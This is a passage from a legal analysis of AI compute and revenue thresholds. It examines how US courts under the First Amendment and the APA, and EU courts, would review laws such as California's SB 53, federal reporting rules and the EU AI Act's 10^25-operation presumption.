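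The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" terms to mention that losing clients might still owe costs. For decades courts used it for most factual disclosures by businesses. But in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a California law that made licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. One reason was that abortion is a controversial subject.

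Companies have since argued that many other subjects are controversial. The Ninth Circuit has agreed about cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and for the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists dispute the risk. But in 2019 it upheld a notice about radiation from cell phones, reasoning that the notice didn't make shops take sides in a heated political controversy.

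### Compelled reports in the Ninth Circuit

A 2022 California law, AB 587, required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on how they moderated content. The reports had to state whether and how a company's terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and other listed categories. The owner of X (formerly Twitter) sued. The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law. A Ninth Circuit panel reversed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith.

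In Smith's view, a company's terms of service may be commercial speech, but its opinions about them are not. The law required each company to restate its practices in the state's terms and reveal its views on politically divisive subjects. The option to report having no policy did not change his view. When California defended the law as only a transparency measure, Smith asked "transparency into what?" A law requiring companies to disclose their managers' political affiliations would also inform consumers, but that disclosure would not be commercial speech.

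The panel therefore applied strict scrutiny. California could have required companies to say whether they moderated a category without making them define it, so the law was probably not narrowly tailored. The state had not argued that its law could pass that test. The panel did not decide whether the more ordinary duties, such as reporting the text of the terms, were valid.

In the same year the Ninth Circuit also applied strict scrutiny to a California law that required online services to assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful content. The judges were troubled that businesses had to give an opinion on a risk. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that the case involved no heated political dispute.

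The most recent ruling came on November 9, 2026, in Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez, a challenge to two California climate laws. SB 253 makes companies with more than $1 billion in revenue report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 makes companies with more than $500 million in revenue publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the Ninth Circuit let the state require figures for a company's own emissions and for the energy it buys. It held that all of SB 261 probably violated the First Amendment, as did the requirement to report indirect emissions, such as those from suppliers and customers. At the January hearing, the judges had asked where to draw the line between standardized data and narrative that depends on judgment, according to FBT Gibbons' *After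 Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026).

### Which kind of report does SB 53 require?

SB 53 requires both kinds of disclosure. Every developer above the 10^26-operation threshold must publish plain facts about a new model, such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. These facts look like the emissions figures. A large developer must also explain how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, and what its assessments found. These disclosures look more like the climate-risk reports or the reports about children.

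A developer would argue that the state chose and defined the term "catastrophic risk," so a company has to describe its product in terms it might reject. Experts disagree about how likely a language model is to help someone kill 50 people, much as they disagree about whether glyphosate causes cancer. No company has a commercial reason to announce that its product might help build a weapon.

California has good answers to some of these objections. The framework concerns a particular product, and business customers may well want to compare how carefully developers test their models. Several developers published such frameworks before any law required them, which suggests that they saw some commercial value in them. Each developer also chooses its own risk thresholds, and the law does not require any particular conclusion about whether its model is dangerous. The state could add that developers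 already make public claims about safety and that the framework lets customers check those claims. This would bring the duty closer to *Zauderer*'s original purpose of preventing deception.

The basic report will probably survive in the Ninth Circuit. The framework is at serious risk of being struck down there after *Sanchez*, because a forward-looking account of catastrophic risk depends on judgment at least as much as an account of climate risk does. A court could still uphold the framework on the ground that SB 53 concerns the product itself, whereas a bank's exposure to floods is only loosely related to what it sells. New York and Illinois are in other circuits, which don't have to follow the Ninth.

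SB 53's revenue threshold is more vulnerable to a free-speech claim than its compute threshold, because the duties that depend most on judgment start at $500 million in revenue. If A won such a claim, it could still have to keep a safety framework and follow it. To decide that, a court would ask whether the legislature would have wanted the rest of the law without the publication duty.

### How strictly do courts examine the line itself?

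Once a stricter test applies, the government may also have to explain why its law covers some speakers and exempts others. California failed to do this in *NIFLA*. Its notice requirement applied only to licensed clinics that mainly offered family planning or pregnancy care and met at least two of six listed criteria. The state said the notice was meant to tell low-income women about public services. The Supreme Court responded that nearly 1,000 community clinics served such women and that the law left out most of them without explanation, which cast doubt on the stated purpose. The requirement failed even under intermediate scrutiny. Under rational-basis review, California could have answered that it was addressing the problem one step at a time.

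The government did better in two cases from 2025. In Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton, the Supreme Court reviewed a Texas law that made commercial websites check visitors' ages if more than one-third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. Six justices applied intermediate scrutiny, because the state may keep such material from children and the law burdened adults only incidentally. The challengers pointed out that children could find the same material through search engines, which the law exempted, and on social media sites below the one-third line. The Court held that Texas did not have to address the whole problem at once. Texas could also reasonably think that a site was less suitable for children if more of its content was sexual, and it did not have to show that one-third was a better cutoff than one-quarter.

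TikTok v. Garland concerned a federal law that barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. The law also had a general category that let the president cover other foreign-controlled apps with more than a million monthly users. A 20% stake held from a country such as China could be enough to meet the ownership criterion, and sites for product and travel reviews were exempt. TikTok argued that Congress had ignored other companies that collect as much data. The justices applied intermediate scrutiny and unanimously upheld the law as applied to TikTok, repeating that the First Amendment contains "no freestanding underinclusiveness limitation".

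But the Court never reviewed the million-user threshold. Congress had named TikTok in the statute, so the general criteria did not affect the outcome, and the justices declined to decide whether the exemption for review sites was valid. They relied on facts about TikTok, including its roughly 170 million American users and China's power over its parent company, and stressed that the holding was narrow. The case shows that size and foreign control can justify treating a company differently, but it offers little guidance on how a court would review a numerical threshold.

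SB 53 looks more like the Texas law than the clinic notice, because the legislature gave reasons for both of its thresholds and the revenue floor reduces the number of companies that have to speak. But the state would have to support the link between compute and capability with evidence, and A could cite the committee's doubts that compute is a good proxy for capability. Those doubts would hardly matter under rational-basis review. A could also ask why the public should see its framework but not C's, when C's model used as much compute. The state would answer that C still publishes the basic report.

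That answer might not be enough under strict scrutiny. In Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state had not restricted violent cartoons and films. A gap that Texas could leave in its law under intermediate scrutiny could invalidate a law under strict scrutiny.

So far, though, the Ninth Circuit's disclosure cases have depended on the content of the required disclosures, not on which companies had to make them. AB 587 exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue, and Smith mentioned this only in a footnote. In *Sanchez*, the same $1 billion threshold applied to the emissions reports that the court allowed and the ones that it blocked.

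### Laws aimed at one company

A threshold can also single out particular speakers. In 1934 Louisiana taxed the advertising revenue of newspapers that sold more than 20,000 copies a week. The tax applied to thirteen papers, and all but one had opposed Senator Huey Long, who controlled the state's politics. The Supreme Court struck it down in Grosjean v. American Press Co. (1936). In Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue (1983), the Court struck down Minnesota's tax on ink and paper without finding any bad motive. That tax exempted the first $100,000 of supplies each year, so only 11 publishers owed anything in 1974, and one of them paid about two-thirds of the total.

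An AI developer would first have to persuade a court that training or releasing a model is comparable to publishing a newspaper. Even then, a special characteristic of the speaker can justify different treatment, under a rule the Court applied in *TikTok*. A state could plausibly say that the ability to help with a biological attack is such a characteristic. The developer's argument for a stricter test would be much stronger if the threshold covered only its laboratory and the legislature had chosen the figure after the laboratory criticized the legislature.

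A company can also bring a separate claim for retaliation. It has to show that the government acted against it because of protected speech, and the government can then try to prove that it would have done the same anyway. The claim suits decisions by officials better than general statutes, because courts seldom strike down an otherwise valid law over legislators' motives. Smith gave the officials' intentions no weight in the X case. The main current example in AI is the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, filed a brief arguing that those actions are unconstitutional. A law that let an official designate individual models would be more open to this claim than a fixed compute threshold, since the official would be choosing the company.

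### The dormant commerce clause

The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against businesses from other states. In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The Court refused to create a near-automatic rule against state laws with large effects outside the state. The justices split over whether courts may still weigh a law's burden on interstate trade against its local benefits, but most thought judges sometimes may.

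SB 53 treats a developer in Texas and one in San Francisco the same, so a challenger would have to rely on that balancing test and would probably lose. A numerical threshold can still discriminate against out-of-state companies in practice. Massachusetts once gave wineries producing up to 30,000 gallons a year better access to customers than larger ones. Every winery in the state was under that limit, while large producers elsewhere made almost all of the country's wine. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2010. An AI threshold would have the same problem if a state set it just above its own developers and just below their out-of-state rivals.

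### The suits so far

Nobody appears to have sued over SB 53. The case most likely to affect it is a challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. xAI asked a federal court to block the law. AB 2013 has no compute or revenue threshold. It covers generative AI available to Californians, exempting only systems used solely for security, systems used solely to operate aircraft, and defense systems available only to the federal government.

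On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request for an injunction against California's AI training data law. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he treated the required summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. He was inclined to see them as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, which was not enough for an injunction. xAI's trade-secret argument also failed at that stage because the company had not identified its secrets precisely, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

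xAI did raise coverage in one argument, saying the law left unclear whether developers had to report on systems they had licensed from others or adapted. Bernal declined to rule on this because xAI hadn't alleged that it had any such systems. Anyone challenging SB 53's unclear rule on fine-tuning another company's model would presumably need to have fine-tuned one.

xAI's appeal appears to be still pending in the Ninth Circuit. California's attorney general calls the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), and the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a supporting brief that stresses the public's need to know how these systems work. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports lawyers' fears that a ruling for xAI could undo other disclosure laws. If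 the court confined commercial speech to offers of a transaction, even SB 53's basic report could face strict scrutiny.

The federal government has also begun to challenge state AI laws. In January 2026 the attorney general set up a task force to do so, arguing in the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) that a "patchwork" of state rules makes compliance hard, particularly for start-ups. After *Ross*, that argument is constitutionally weak without a federal statute behind it. In April the department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, apparently its first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the president's December 2025 order on the subject, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026).

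In the Colorado suit, the Justice Department objects on equal-protection grounds that the law makes companies prevent unintended disparities by race and sex but exempts some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that classify people by race. A threshold set in computing operations or dollars does not do that, so the claim would not help a developer challenging one.

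xAI has also sued Minnesota over its ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images of real people. In September 2026 a judge denied an injunction, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). A developer asking for an emergency order against SB 53 now would have to explain a much longer delay.

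## What must a US agency show when it sets or changes the number?

Unlike a legislature, a federal agency that set a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to explain the number when it issued the rule, and a court would judge the rule by that explanation. But an agency can usually change a number faster than a legislature can, which is a good reason to let an agency set it, as Executive Order 14110 did with the Department of Commerce.

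### The duty to explain

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs most federal rulemaking, requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". This test was once easy to meet. *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (Pierce, 2026) describes a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court upheld an agency's decision because the agency's lawyer could suggest a plausible reason for it. Courts still judge statutes that way under rational-basis review.

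The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co.* (1983). In 1977 the Department of Transportation required carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seat belts, and its safety agency expected airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, and drivers could permanently detach most of those belts. The agency concluded that the requirement, which would cost about $1 billion, might save few lives, and dropped it. The Court found this arbitrary because the agency did not consider the obvious alternative of requiring airbags.

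Justice White wrote that a rule is normally arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or gave one too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of opinion.

Under *State Farm*, a court may not uphold an agency's rule for a reason the agency did not give. The cable exemption in *Beach* survived because Congress had written it. If the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had written it, the FCC would probably have lost the case, because it admitted that it knew of almost no policy behind the exemption.

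The same test applies when an agency relaxes a rule. An agency would need evidence to justify raising a compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^27, just as it would to justify lowering it to 10^25. Four justices, dissenting in part in *State Farm*, thought that a new administration could reappraise a rule's costs and benefits according to its own philosophy.

Appeals courts have also required agencies to publish the data they rely on and answer well-supported objections. So if a developer submitted test results suggesting that models trained with 10^26 operations are harmless, the agency would have to respond.

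Pierce warns that the Supreme Court may weaken these duties, because the APA's text hardly mentions them and most current justices favor close reading of the text. Justice Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, wrote in 2008 that the duty to publish data has no basis in the statute. But in a unanimous 2025 decision about e-cigarettes, the Court still relied on the duty to explain a change of position.

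The APA binds agencies, and the Supreme Court does not regard the president as one, so nobody could have challenged the 10^26 figure in Executive Order 14110 as arbitrary under the Act. A final Commerce Department rule that adopted the same figure could have been challenged on that ground.

### When a rough proxy is good enough

Courts let agencies use imperfect proxies if they explain them. The closest example to a compute threshold is *WorldCom, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2001), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency rules. The FCC had decided to give local telephone companies more freedom over certain prices where they faced enough competition. Measuring competition directly would have been slow, so the FCC counted how many of a company's wire centers, the buildings where its lines meet, contained competitors' equipment.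 For one type of service, a company got some freedom once competitors had equipment in 15% of its wire centers in a metropolitan area, and more at 50%. It could also qualify with fewer centers if they brought in enough of its revenue.

Long-distance companies, which paid those prices, objected that equipment was a poor proxy for competition. The D.C. Circuit accepted that equipment might well be a poor measure of market share. It upheld the rule because competitors that have already paid for equipment are hard to drive out of a market, which limits how far the local company can abuse its position. The FCC had also compared its proxy with the alternatives commenters proposed, and it was entitled to prefer a test that was easy to check.

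The judges took a similar view of the percentages. An agency "may not pluck a number out of thin air", and it can't avoid review by calling the number a policy decision. It has to explain how its number relates to the concern, and the number has to fall within a "zone of reasonableness", but it doesn't have to be the best number. The FCC had evidence from actual markets. For example, where competitors had equipment in about 18% of wire centers, they also had more than 2,000 miles of their own fiber.

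An agency could defend a compute threshold on the same grounds. Compute is easy to check, and the agency wouldn't have to prove that 10^26 was a better threshold than 2 × 10^26. But it would need evidence comparable to the fiber evidence, such as tests showing that models near the threshold can do something that worries the regulator.

### The cable cap

The FCC lost two cases over another number because it lacked evidence of this kind. In 1992 Congress told it to limit the share of subscribers that one cable company could serve, so that no company could unfairly keep a new channel from reaching viewers. The FCC set the cap at 30%. It later defended the cap by calculating that a new channel needed about 15 million subscribers to survive, or roughly 20% of a market of 80 million. The FCC estimated that the channel would reach only about half the customers of the companies that agreed to carry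 it, so it needed access to companies serving 40% of the market.

This calculation supports a cap of 60%. If a company with 60% of the market rejected a new channel, the channel could still turn to companies serving the other 40%. The FCC got to 30% by assuming that the two largest companies might both reject it. In *Time Warner Entertainment Co. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2001), the D.C. Circuit found no evidence that cable companies had colluded against new channels or were likely to. It also held that Congress had not authorized the FCC to guard against two companies independently making the same choice. The court reversed the cap because it exceeded the FCC's authority, and it required real evidence of harm because the cap restricted the companies' speech.

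The FCC had also limited to 40% the share of a cable system's channels that could carry programs from the owner's affiliates. It explained the figure only by saying it believed 40% balanced the competing goals. The judges asked what made 50% too high and 30% too low. They accepted that any numerical line is partly arbitrary and that nobody could show why 40% was better than 39% or 41%. The FCC failed because it had not connected its number to the harms and benefits it described.

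In 2008 the FCC readopted the 30% cap with a new calculation. It estimated that a channel needed 19 million of the 96 million subscribers and would reach only about 27% of the customers of companies that carried it. On those figures a channel needed access to 70% of the market, so no company could have more than 30%.

In *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2009), the D.C. Circuit struck down the FCC's cap on a cable company's share of subscribers as arbitrary and capricious because the agency had not adequately accounted for competition from satellite television. Satellite companies had grown from 18% to 33% of subscribers in six years, so a cable customer who wanted a missing channel could often switch. The FCC's estimate of how many subscribers a channel needed used data that ended in 2001. The FCC said that satellite competition was difficult to measure, but the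 court held that difficulty may justify simplifying assumptions, not leaving out an obviously relevant factor. The FCC also suggested that the cost of switching kept customers with cable, but almost half of satellite customers had previously subscribed to cable.

A court sometimes leaves a defective rule in force while the agency repairs it. The D.C. Circuit refused to do so in *Comcast* because the FCC had twice failed to justify its 30% cap and the cable industry had changed so much. The cap had stayed the same since 1993, while the number of cable networks had grown fivefold. A compute threshold could become vulnerable in the same way if an agency kept readopting the same number based on old data.

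### The benzene limit

An agency needs a different kind of evidence if its statute requires it to show danger. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used to allow 10 parts per million of benzene, an industrial chemical that can cause leukemia, in workplace air. In 1978 it lowered the limit to 1 part per million under a general policy on substances that cause cancer. Unless someone had clearly proved that a certain level was safe, OSHA assumed that no level was and set the limit as low as industry could manage.

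In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), five Supreme Court justices rejected OSHA's new, lower limit on workplace exposure to benzene. Justice Stevens, whose opinion three of the others joined at least in part, held that OSHA first had to find that benzene posed a significant risk in the workplace and that a lower limit was therefore necessary. Most of OSHA's explanation concerned exposures well above 10 parts per million, and the evidence of harm at 10 was "sketchy at best". The new limit would have required about $266 million in capital spending to reduce exposure for about 35,000 workers.

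Justice Rehnquist, the fifth vote, thought Congress had given OSHA too little guidance, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst.* Chief Justice Burger added that an agency with little evidence of a health risk should avoid extravagant regulation.

OSHA's *Benzene* (1987) later adopted the same limit of 1 part per million. This time the agency had more data and an estimate that about 10 in 1,000 workers would die even at the new limit, according to The Synergist's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), and the limit stood. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* estimates that during the delay 9,600 workers were breathing air with between 1 and 10 parts per million of benzene, and another 370 were breathing air with more than 10.

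If Congress let an agency regulate any AI model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe, the agency couldn't set the threshold at 10^24 operations just because nobody had proved smaller models safe. It would need to estimate what models of that size could help someone do, though it wouldn't need certainty or a precise probability. The 1987 benzene rule suggests that the same number can fail for lack of evidence and later succeed.

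### The 2024 reporting proposal

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies report every quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations, including how they protected the model and how it performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to report. The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies would exceed either threshold. It had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal.

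The bureau kept the order's figure of 10^26 for models but raised the minimum networking speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits a second. A final rule would have needed reasons for both figures. Citing the president's number would not have been enough, because it was only a placeholder.

The bureau had no model above the threshold to test in 2024, so it would have had to extrapolate from smaller models and predict that the next generation might be dangerous. *WorldCom* would have helped the bureau defend that prediction, because the judges accepted the FCC's forecasts about competition and said that an agency doesn't need "metaphysical certainty". The bureau's position would also have been stronger because the rule only required reports, so a mistaken prediction would have burdened a company little.

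An agency that proposed the same threshold today would have to study the models that now exceed 10^26. It would also have to address distillation and models that do much of their computing when they answer queries. Commenters would certainly raise both issues, and an agency that ignored them would repeat the FCC's mistake over satellite television.

The proposal's legal basis was probably easier to challenge than its threshold. The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president collect information about the industries that national defense depends on. Critics argued that this power covers surveys of industrial capacity but not regular reports on the safety of a commercial product. If a court had agreed, the rule would have failed even with good evidence for the threshold.

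### Does the agency have the power?

Bolinder (2026) argues that courts must decide whether Congress gave an agency the power to act before they ask whether the agency acted arbitrarily. If Congress fixed the number itself, the agency lacks the power to change it.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to change a threshold set by statute. The Clean Air Act requires permits for facilities that emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. These thresholds work for pollutants like sulfur dioxide, but facilities emit far more carbon dioxide. When the EPA decided that the permit rules covered greenhouse gases, it calculated that the number of facilities needing operating permits would rise from under 15,000 to about 6.1 million, so it raised the threshold for greenhouse gases to 100,000 tons a year.

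In Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA (2014), the Supreme Court held that the agency could not rewrite clear statutory numbers to suit its own policy. Applying those numbers to greenhouse gases produced absurd results, and the Court said the EPA should have concluded that it had misread the Act and that greenhouse gases alone did not trigger the permit requirement. The EPA could disregard trivial amounts of greenhouse gas from facilities that already needed permits because of other pollutants, but it had to justify its 75,000-ton cutoff on proper grounds.

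A federal compute threshold could put an agency in the EPA's position. Suppose Congress fixed a threshold of 10^25 operations without a revenue test, and cheaper chips brought hundreds of start-ups above it by 2030. The agency couldn't raise the threshold to 10^27 itself to spare them and would have to ask Congress to do it.

Congress might instead regulate "frontier models" and leave the term vague. Until 2024, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, a rule known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court abolished the rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.

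*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute over small electric motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to write efficiency standards for them, and in 2010 the department defined them as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was not small. In 2011 a court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today the department could still argue that Congress had implicitly left the definition to it by telling it to write the standards. If that argument failed, the judges would choose whichever definition they thought fit the statute better.

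A similar dispute could arise over compute. If Congress copied the performance test in the May 2024 version of SB 1047, which compared models with those trained on 10^26 operations in 2024, an agency would probably want to publish an equivalent compute figure each year, such as 3 × 10^25 operations for 2028. If the statute did not authorize the agency to publish that figure, a developer that used 4 × 10^25 operations could ask a court to disregard it.

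Congress can avoid this problem by explicitly granting the agency power. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023), in *Defining “Frontier AI”*, cite a pesticide statute under which a "pest" includes any organism that the head of the EPA declares to be one. A court reviewing an AI threshold set under such a clause would ask whether the agency had stayed within its power, and then whether it had explained its decision well enough under *State Farm*.

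An agency with explicit power to set a compute figure might not have the power to use a different kind of test. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets an agency define and update the technical conditions for a frontier model. After using a compute threshold for ten years, the agency adds a capability threshold to cover a new system that reaches frontier abilities with little training compute. A court might strike down the new test under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in West Virginia v. EPA (2022) to reject limits on carbon emissions from power plants. A court would be less likely to apply it to a rule requiring quarterly reports from 15 companies than to a licensing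 system for a whole industry.

Congress could grant the power very broadly to prevent this, but a challenger could then argue that it had given away its power to legislate. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. Several justices have wanted a stricter test, but in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025) the Court kept the lenient one by six votes to three.

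*Consumers' Research* concerned a charge on telecommunications companies that pays for phone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. Congress had required only that the funding be "sufficient", and the challengers argued that Congress had to set a rate or a cap. The majority disagreed, reasoning that the FCC could not collect more than the programs needed. A statute would give an agency at least as much guidance if it told the agency to cover the models most capable of contributing to a catastrophe and to spare developers whose models pose no such risk.

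### How quickly can an agency act?

Even with clear authority, an agency usually has to publish a proposal, take comments and answer them before it can change a rule. Van Arsdale and Frazier report estimates that this takes between six months and more than four years. The Department of Transportation's average was about 18 months. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, it would grow 8- to 11-fold during an 18-month rulemaking.

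An agency can skip the comment period for "good cause", as the Department of Agriculture did for decades when it set weekly limits on sales of certain crops. Congress can also shorten the procedure or let an agency take comments after a rule takes effect. But an agency's regulation can't automatically adopt later versions of an outside standard, because the agency has to specify which version it is adopting. For example, it couldn't define frontier models as whichever ones a research group currently lists as the largest, though Congress could do that in a statute.

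California's legislature considered a faster process for SB 53, letting the attorney general adjust the law's scope by regulation, but rejected it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal of this power among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

This change makes the threshold harder to update and harder to challenge. The federal APA does not cover state agencies, but California has its own version, under which courts can strike down a regulation that is arbitrary or lacks supporting evidence. A developer could have used that law to challenge a new threshold from the attorney general, but can't use it against the Department of Technology's annual recommendations because they aren't binding. If the department recommends raising the threshold to 10^27 and the legislature does nothing, a developer at 2 × 10^26 stays covered. To challenge the threshold,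 it would have to argue, as in *Chastleton*, that the facts have changed.

### Supercomputers and export controls

The United States has already tried to regulate fast-improving computers with a numerical threshold. In the 1990s, exporters needed a license to sell powerful computers to certain countries, and the government measured power in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From 1996, for a group of countries that included China, Russia and India, the limit was 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian buyers. In 1997 Congress required exporters to notify the government before sending those countries any computer above 2,000 MTOPS. The president could raise that threshold, but only after reporting to Congress and waiting 180 days.

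Ordinary computers soon became fast enough for the controls to apply. In 1999 the controls covered Apple's new desktop, the Power Mac G4, and Apple ran an advertisement boasting that the government had classified it as a weapon. The Clinton administration raised the limits repeatedly, and in 2000 Congress cut the waiting period to 60 days. By 2002 the limit was 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the 1996 limit for military buyers.

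Raising the number did not fix a deeper problem with the unit. An MTOPS rating described one machine, so a buyer could get the power of a supercomputer by connecting many cheaper machines that needed no license. The government replaced MTOPS in 2006 with a measure based on floating-point operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the controls as "ineffective at best" for several years before then.

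The same thing could happen to training compute. A regulator could keep up with bigger training runs by raising the threshold from time to time. But if developers came to rely mainly on distillation, or on computing done when a model answers queries, no training compute threshold would pick out the most dangerous models. An agency that Congress had authorized only to adjust the figure would then need a new statute to use a different measure.

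The government could revise the supercomputer limits freely partly because courts have little power to review export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the APA, including the APA's provisions on judicial review. The main export statute before it had a similar exemption. A company can still argue that an export rule violates the Constitution or exceeds the government's power, but it generally can't argue that the number is arbitrary. The same restrictions on review apply to the limits on AI chip exports.

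The Commerce Department has used these powers to set a compute threshold. In January 2025 it announced that exporters would need a license to send certain countries the weights (numerical parameters) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May it said it would rescind the rule. Under *State Farm* it would otherwise have had to justify both decisions with evidence. The 2024 reporting proposal would have been subject to arbitrary-and-capricious review, because the Defense Production Act exempts its regulations only from the APA's usual rulemaking procedure, and it still requires at least 30 days for public comment.

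## How would EU courts review the 10^25 presumption?

EU courts would very probably uphold the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. They have upheld a similar threshold of 45 million users for the largest online platforms, and they give EU lawmakers wide discretion over such choices. A developer would have a better chance arguing about its own model, because the Act lets it try to rebut the presumption. It could also argue from the European Commission's duty to keep the figure current, although few parties could sue directly to enforce that duty.

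Companies usually sue EU institutions in the General Court, and the Court of Justice hears appeals on points of law. The Court of Justice also answers questions about EU law that national courts refer to it.

### The tests

Equal treatment forbids lawmakers from treating comparable situations differently, or different situations alike, without an objective justification. Proportionality requires a measure to suit its aim and go no further than necessary to achieve it. In theory, proportionality is much stricter than American rational-basis review, under which courts never ask whether a milder rule would have worked.

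The courts apply both principles less strictly when lawmakers have to make political, economic or social choices or complex technical assessments. They then find a measure disproportionate only if it is manifestly inappropriate to its aim, and find that a distinction breaches equal treatment only if it is arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate.

The Court of Justice applied this lenient standard to a numerical limit in Afton Chemical (C-343/09, 2010). An EU directive capped a metallic fuel additive, MMT, at 6 milligrams of manganese per litre of fuel from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014. Afton, which made the additive, argued that the science did not justify the limits and that the Commission's impact assessment did not support them. The Court upheld the limits because an impact assessment does not bind Parliament or the Council, and because the precautionary principle allows lawmakers to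 restrict a product while scientists are still uncertain how much harm it does. The US Supreme Court rejected similar reasoning when it struck down the benzene limit.

But the Court said in *Afton* that the institutions must be able to show that they actually used their discretion and took all the relevant factors into account. The EU's lawyers therefore can't rely on a justification that nobody considered at the time, although US government lawyers could in the cable case, *Beach*.

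Arcelor (C-127/07, 2008) is the main precedent on under-inclusiveness. The EU's emissions trading scheme covered steel but left out chemicals and non-ferrous metals such as aluminum. The Court of Justice agreed with the steelmakers that the sectors were comparable, since all emit greenhouse gases, and that the scheme put steel at a disadvantage. It still found the difference in treatment justified. The chemical industry had about 34,000 installations, compared with about 10,000 in the whole scheme, so including it would have made a new and complicated system much harder to run. The non-ferrous metals industry emitted 16.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990, compared with 174.8 million for steel.

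The Court of Justice allowed lawmakers to proceed step by step, as the US Supreme Court did in *Lee Optical*, but unlike the US court it expected them to choose each step on objective criteria and to review the scheme's coverage at reasonable intervals. A threshold that nobody reviews is therefore somewhat more vulnerable to legal challenge in the EU than in the United States.

### Amazon and the 45-million line

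The closest precedent is the General Court of the EU's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025). The Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. These platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, pay for independent audits, publish a searchable archive of their advertisements and give researchers access to data. In February 2023 Amazon announced that its store had passed the threshold, and in April the Commission designated the store a very large online platform. Amazon argued that the threshold itself was unlawful, but didn't dispute the user count.

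Amazon mainly argued that marketplaces don't cause systemic risk because, unlike banks, they don't form a system in which one company's problems can bring down others. The judges replied that the DSA is about risks to society as a whole, which a platform can create by exposing a large part of the population to illegal content or dangerous products. They held that lawmakers had made no manifest error in thinking that a marketplace with 45 million users might do so.

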